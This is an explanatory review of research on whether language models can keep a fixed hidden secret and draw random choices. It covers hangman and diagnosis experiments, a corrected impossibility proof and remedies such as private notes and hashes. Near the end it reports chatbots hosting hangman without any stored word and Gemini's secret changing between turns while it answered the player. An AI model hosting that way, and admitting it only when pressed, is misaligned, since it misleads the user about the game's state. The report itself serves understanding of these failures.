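Their third test used a mathematical trick. The model had to imagine four numbers, then duplicate, move and remove some of them according to instructions. One number is set aside along the way, and the routine guarantees that the last number left is the same as that one. When models answered without written reasoning, the two matched in at most 26% of trials. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145. Once the numbers are written down, the task is ordinary bookkeeping.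 (Matching numbers don't always show that a model followed the steps, since answering "7" to both questions would also pass.)

### Replaying the same game

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues replayed games from the same point, which can reveal that a model is making up its secret as it goes, even if its probabilities are perfect. In hangman, the model was supposed to choose a word and show which letters the player had found. In the other game, it had to choose a medical condition and answer questions about symptoms, as a chatbot might to help a medical student practise diagnosis.

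A simple program played against the model for four turns. The researchers then copied the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the conversation so far, and one of them was the secret the model had revealed. To pass, the model had to confirm that one and deny the other four, without having given the secret away earlier.

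The figures are the percentages of 50 games that each model passed, with hangman before the slash and diagnosis after it:

| What the model could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 2 / 2 | 6 / 50 | 4 / 20 | 8 / 18 |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
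| Private note, edited when the model chose | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Private note, updated every turn | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

A host that said "yes" to each candidate independently with a probability of 20% would pass 8% of the time, and no other fixed probability does better. Models that had only the visible conversation scored close to that in hangman, at 2% to 12%. Mem0 and similar systems helped little in hangman because they store facts from the conversation, such as which letters the player has guessed, and the secret word had never appeared in the conversation.

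The models failed in different ways. In hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words, while GPT-OSS 20B typically denied every candidate. Qwen3 32B scored at most 20% on diagnosis with any method, probably because it often revealed the condition during the game, a problem that a private note can't fix.

### Is it impossible without private memory?

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a host using only the visible conversation can't play such games properly. Write $H_{t-1}$ for the conversation before turn *t* and $x_t$ for the player's new question. The theorem concerns hosts whose reply $y_t$ depends on nothing else:

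$$y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},x_t)$$

According to the theorem, no such host can guarantee two properties at once. The first is consistency, which means that every reply is correct for the same fixed secret. The second is that at least one other secret still fits the conversation until the rules of the game determine the secret.

The proof starts from a point in the game where two secrets are still possible, such as 7 and 8, and a question that separates them, such as "Is it 7?" The host must say "yes" if the secret is 7 and "no" if it is 8. But the conversation so far is the same in both cases, so the host's probability of saying "yes" is also the same. That probability can't be both 100% and 0%, so the host must sometimes give a wrong answer.

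A host that always picks 7 seems to be a counterexample. It needs no private memory because it can answer every question as if the number were 7. Its replies are correct for a fixed secret, so it is consistent. After it confirms that the number is above 5, the numbers 6, 8, 9 and 10 also fit, so the conversation does not determine the secret. The host meets both definitions as written. The proof fails for this host because it relies on a case where the secret is 8, and this host never picks 8.

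The theorem therefore needs another premise: the secret must be able to differ between two identical conversations. Let *S* be the secret. If 7 and 8 are both real possibilities given the conversation, a consistent reply to "Is it 7?" must carry information about which one it is, so

$$I(y_t;S\mid H_{t-1},x_t)>0$$

For a host that uses only the conversation, this quantity is zero, because nothing connects the reply to *S* except the text already given. With the extra premise, the contradiction follows. Baldelli and colleagues probably intended a premise like this, since they describe the host as having to choose a secret privately, and they conclude in their proof that consistency fails "for some secret". But their definition of consistency is weaker and requires only one fixed secret.

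The corrected theorem still allows a host whose secret depends on the wording of the conversation. It could, for instance, count the letters in the player's first message and use the last digit of the total. The number would vary from game to game, and a player who didn't know the rule would find it hard to predict. But someone with a copy of the host could work it out from the conversation, so the secret would be hidden only from players who had neither the copy nor the rule. Models could in principle do something like this internally, but the low scores in the replayed games suggest that the tested models rarely did so reliably.

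Models also tend to favor one secret. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B most often gave "planet", GPT-OSS 20B "python" and Qwen3 235B "apple". A player who knows these tendencies has a good first guess, even if the host keeps the same word throughout the game.

### Can models draw a number at random?

A good secret must be hard to predict as well as fixed. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) tested six models with 75,600 requests for random numbers, in seven languages and at six temperatures. When the range was 1 to 10, the most common answer by far was 7, which Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 gave about 80% of the time. If one number has a probability of 80%, the entropy of the choice is at most 1.36 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a fair draw. People also favour 7, so the models may have learned this bias from human text.

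Written reasoning did not solve the problem. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 considered rolling dice, using the digits of π and running a Python program it had no way to run, but its choices were still heavily biased. Sometimes it answered with a different number from the one it had chosen in its reasoning.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether a language model knows a distribution and whether it can sample from it. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B sets of 100 coin flips generated by a program and asked whether they came from a coin with a particular bias. The model was good at rejecting flips from coins with a different bias, but flips it produced itself often failed the same check. The researchers also asked it to imitate 101 coins whose probability of a 1 ranged from 0 to 100%. When the request mentioned only the probability of a 1, the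 model's frequencies were off by 25 percentage points on average. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes reduced the error to 12 points, but the best wording differed between models.

This gap makes sense because describing a random choice and making one require different outputs. A model can describe a fair coin by writing "50% heads" with complete certainty, but to flip one, it must give "heads" and "tails" equal probabilities as its next token, or reach them equally often after some reasoning. Training that rewards a single right answer encourages the first kind of output but works against the second.

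In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found evidence that post-training makes the problem worse. They asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning and looked at the probabilities of the first token. The base version of Qwen3 8B gave each digit a probability between 5% and 14%, for an entropy of 3.26 bits, close to the maximum. The post-trained version put 66% on one digit and 31% on another, which reduced the entropy to about 1.1 bits.

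Changing the temperature didn't fix this. Higher temperatures spread the answers more evenly, but the samples still failed statistical tests, and at very high temperatures the models often gave no usable answer. The order of the options also affected the answers. When the list was "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favoured "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, it favoured "left" and "right".

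Such biases matter when an opponent is guessing. Gu and colleagues asked models to choose one of four servers to inspect and told them to choose each equally often, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. If the choice is uniformly random, an attacker gets through 75% of the time. Against three Gemini models, an attacker who knew which server each model inspected least could get through 96.6% to 99.9% of the time by choosing that server.

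Models produce somewhat better random numbers when asked for many at once. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, taking 1,000 numbers for each. When they requested each number separately, ten models failed the statistical test for every distribution, and the other passed only one. When they asked for all 1,000 in one reply, the best model passed 40% of the distributions and the median model 7%. In a long list, a model can choose new numbers to balance the ones already there. Gu and colleagues found that a model given all its earlier numbers got close to an even spread but tended to jump away from the most recent ones, so the draws weren't independent. This balancing doesn't help a model hosting a guessing game, because the host needs only one number.

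A test with 1,000 samples can detect small flaws, but many of the flaws here were large. When asked in separate requests to flip a coin with a 70% chance of a 1, eight of the eleven models were off by 27 to 32 percentage points. A model that always answered 1 would be off by 30 points. Always answering 1 is the best strategy for guessing a flip, but it doesn't reproduce the coin's mix of outcomes.

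Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, used a more lenient test on 448 tasks, including shuffled lists, programs with random output and descriptions of everyday chance events. They drew 100 answers for each task and counted a failure only if the mismatch was extreme, so a true random source passed every task. No model passed more than 40% of the tasks. Being better at other tasks evidently doesn't make a model better at producing random answers, since Qwen3.5 2B, a much smaller model, passed almost 18%, while GPT-5.4 passed about 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5%.

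### Remedies

A host has to choose a secret unpredictably and remember it, and a suspicious player may also want proof that it didn't change. No single remedy does all three:

| Remedy | Does the secret stay fixed? | Is it hard to predict? | Can the player check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private note | yes | only if the model chooses well | no |
| Retained hidden reasoning | yes | only if the model chooses well | no |
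| Outside random source | only if the program keeps the result | yes | no |
| Published hash | only if the host also keeps the secret | only if the choice was | yes |

A private note is text that the model can read on every turn but the player can't see. In the hangman experiments, the most reliable version updated the note in a separate step after every reply. When the model could choose whether to edit the note, it did worse in nearly every case. The notes were typically under 100 tokens.

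Keeping all the hidden reasoning also works, because it contains the secret, but this takes about ten times as much text as a note, and the amount grows with every turn. According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard this reasoning between turns, so a model may choose a word in its reasoning and be unable to see it when the player guesses the first letter.

The simplest way to avoid a biased choice is to have an ordinary program draw the number. The result must then stay in the model's context, hidden from the player. A model can also convert a random number from outside into a draw from another distribution. Gu and colleagues found that strong models could do this well when the conversion was simple.

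Xiao and colleagues used outside randomness differently, through rejection sampling. To imitate a coin with a 70% chance of heads, a program flips a fair coin and the model decides whether to accept the result. It should accept every head and 43% of the tails. Accepted heads are then 50% of all flips and accepted tails about 21%, so heads make up 0.5/0.71, or 70%, of the accepted flips. The model still has to make the 43% decision at random, but the method cut Llama's average error from about 20 points to 6.

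Other methods try to get randomness from the model itself. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, first showed that "random" strings written by models are biased. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters, and Qwen3.5 27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". They therefore had each model write two strings and compare them character by character, recording a 1 when the character in the first string came later in the standard character order and a 0 otherwise. If both characters come from the same distribution, however biased, and are independent, then

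$$P(1)=\frac{1-P(\text{same character})}{2}$$

If the characters match 6% of the time, a 1 has a probability of 47%, which is nearly fair. The resulting bits form a number that the model converts into the required distribution. On the main measure, this method was more accurate than two others in 24 of 25 comparisons. When Qwen3.5 9B wrote multiple-choice questions, it put the correct answer at C 64% of the time when told only to vary the position, but 25% of the time with a version of this method.

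The two strings are not really independent, because the model writes the second with the first in its context. Guo and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows the prompt may be able to predict the strings, so the method is unsuitable for passwords or anything else that must be secure. It would be good enough for a friendly guessing game if the strings stay hidden.

A hash lets the player check that the secret hasn't changed. It is a short code that is easy to compute from a text but practically impossible to reverse. The host publishes the secret's hash at the start and reveals the secret at the end, and the player recomputes the hash to see whether it matches. If the secret is a number from 1 to 10, however, the player could hash all ten numbers and find the answer immediately. The host must therefore add a long random string to the number before hashing, and reveal the string at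 the end too. If a model invents this string itself, the string may be easier to guess than it looks. The host also needs to store both the number and the string privately, because it can't recover them from the hash.

Shanahan and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, writing the object in the visible conversation in encoded form. This keeps the secret from changing and needs no private memory, but the player has to avoid decoding it.

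### What chatbots did in practice

On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tried hangman on ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini with Gemini 3, and Claude with Sonnet 4.5. All three agreed to host, displayed blanks for a word and answered whether it contained an A. None used any of the remedies unprompted. The chatbots acknowledged that they had no stored word only when the researchers asked whether the word was written anywhere.

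Gemini displayed summaries of its reasoning, which showed that its secret word changed between turns. It chose "GALAXY" on the first turn, but on the second it treated the word as "JUNGLE" and told the player there was no A.

When challenged, ChatGPT offered to continue by writing the word in the conversation behind spoiler formatting, Claude by writing it openly, and Gemini by publishing a hash. Gemini also offered to "lock in" a word mentally, which would have repeated the original mistake. These are single conversations from more than a year ago, so they don't show how often the failure occurred or whether newer versions keep a private note. A player can check for a stored word by regenerating the reveal a few times, since a chatbot that has one should name it every time.
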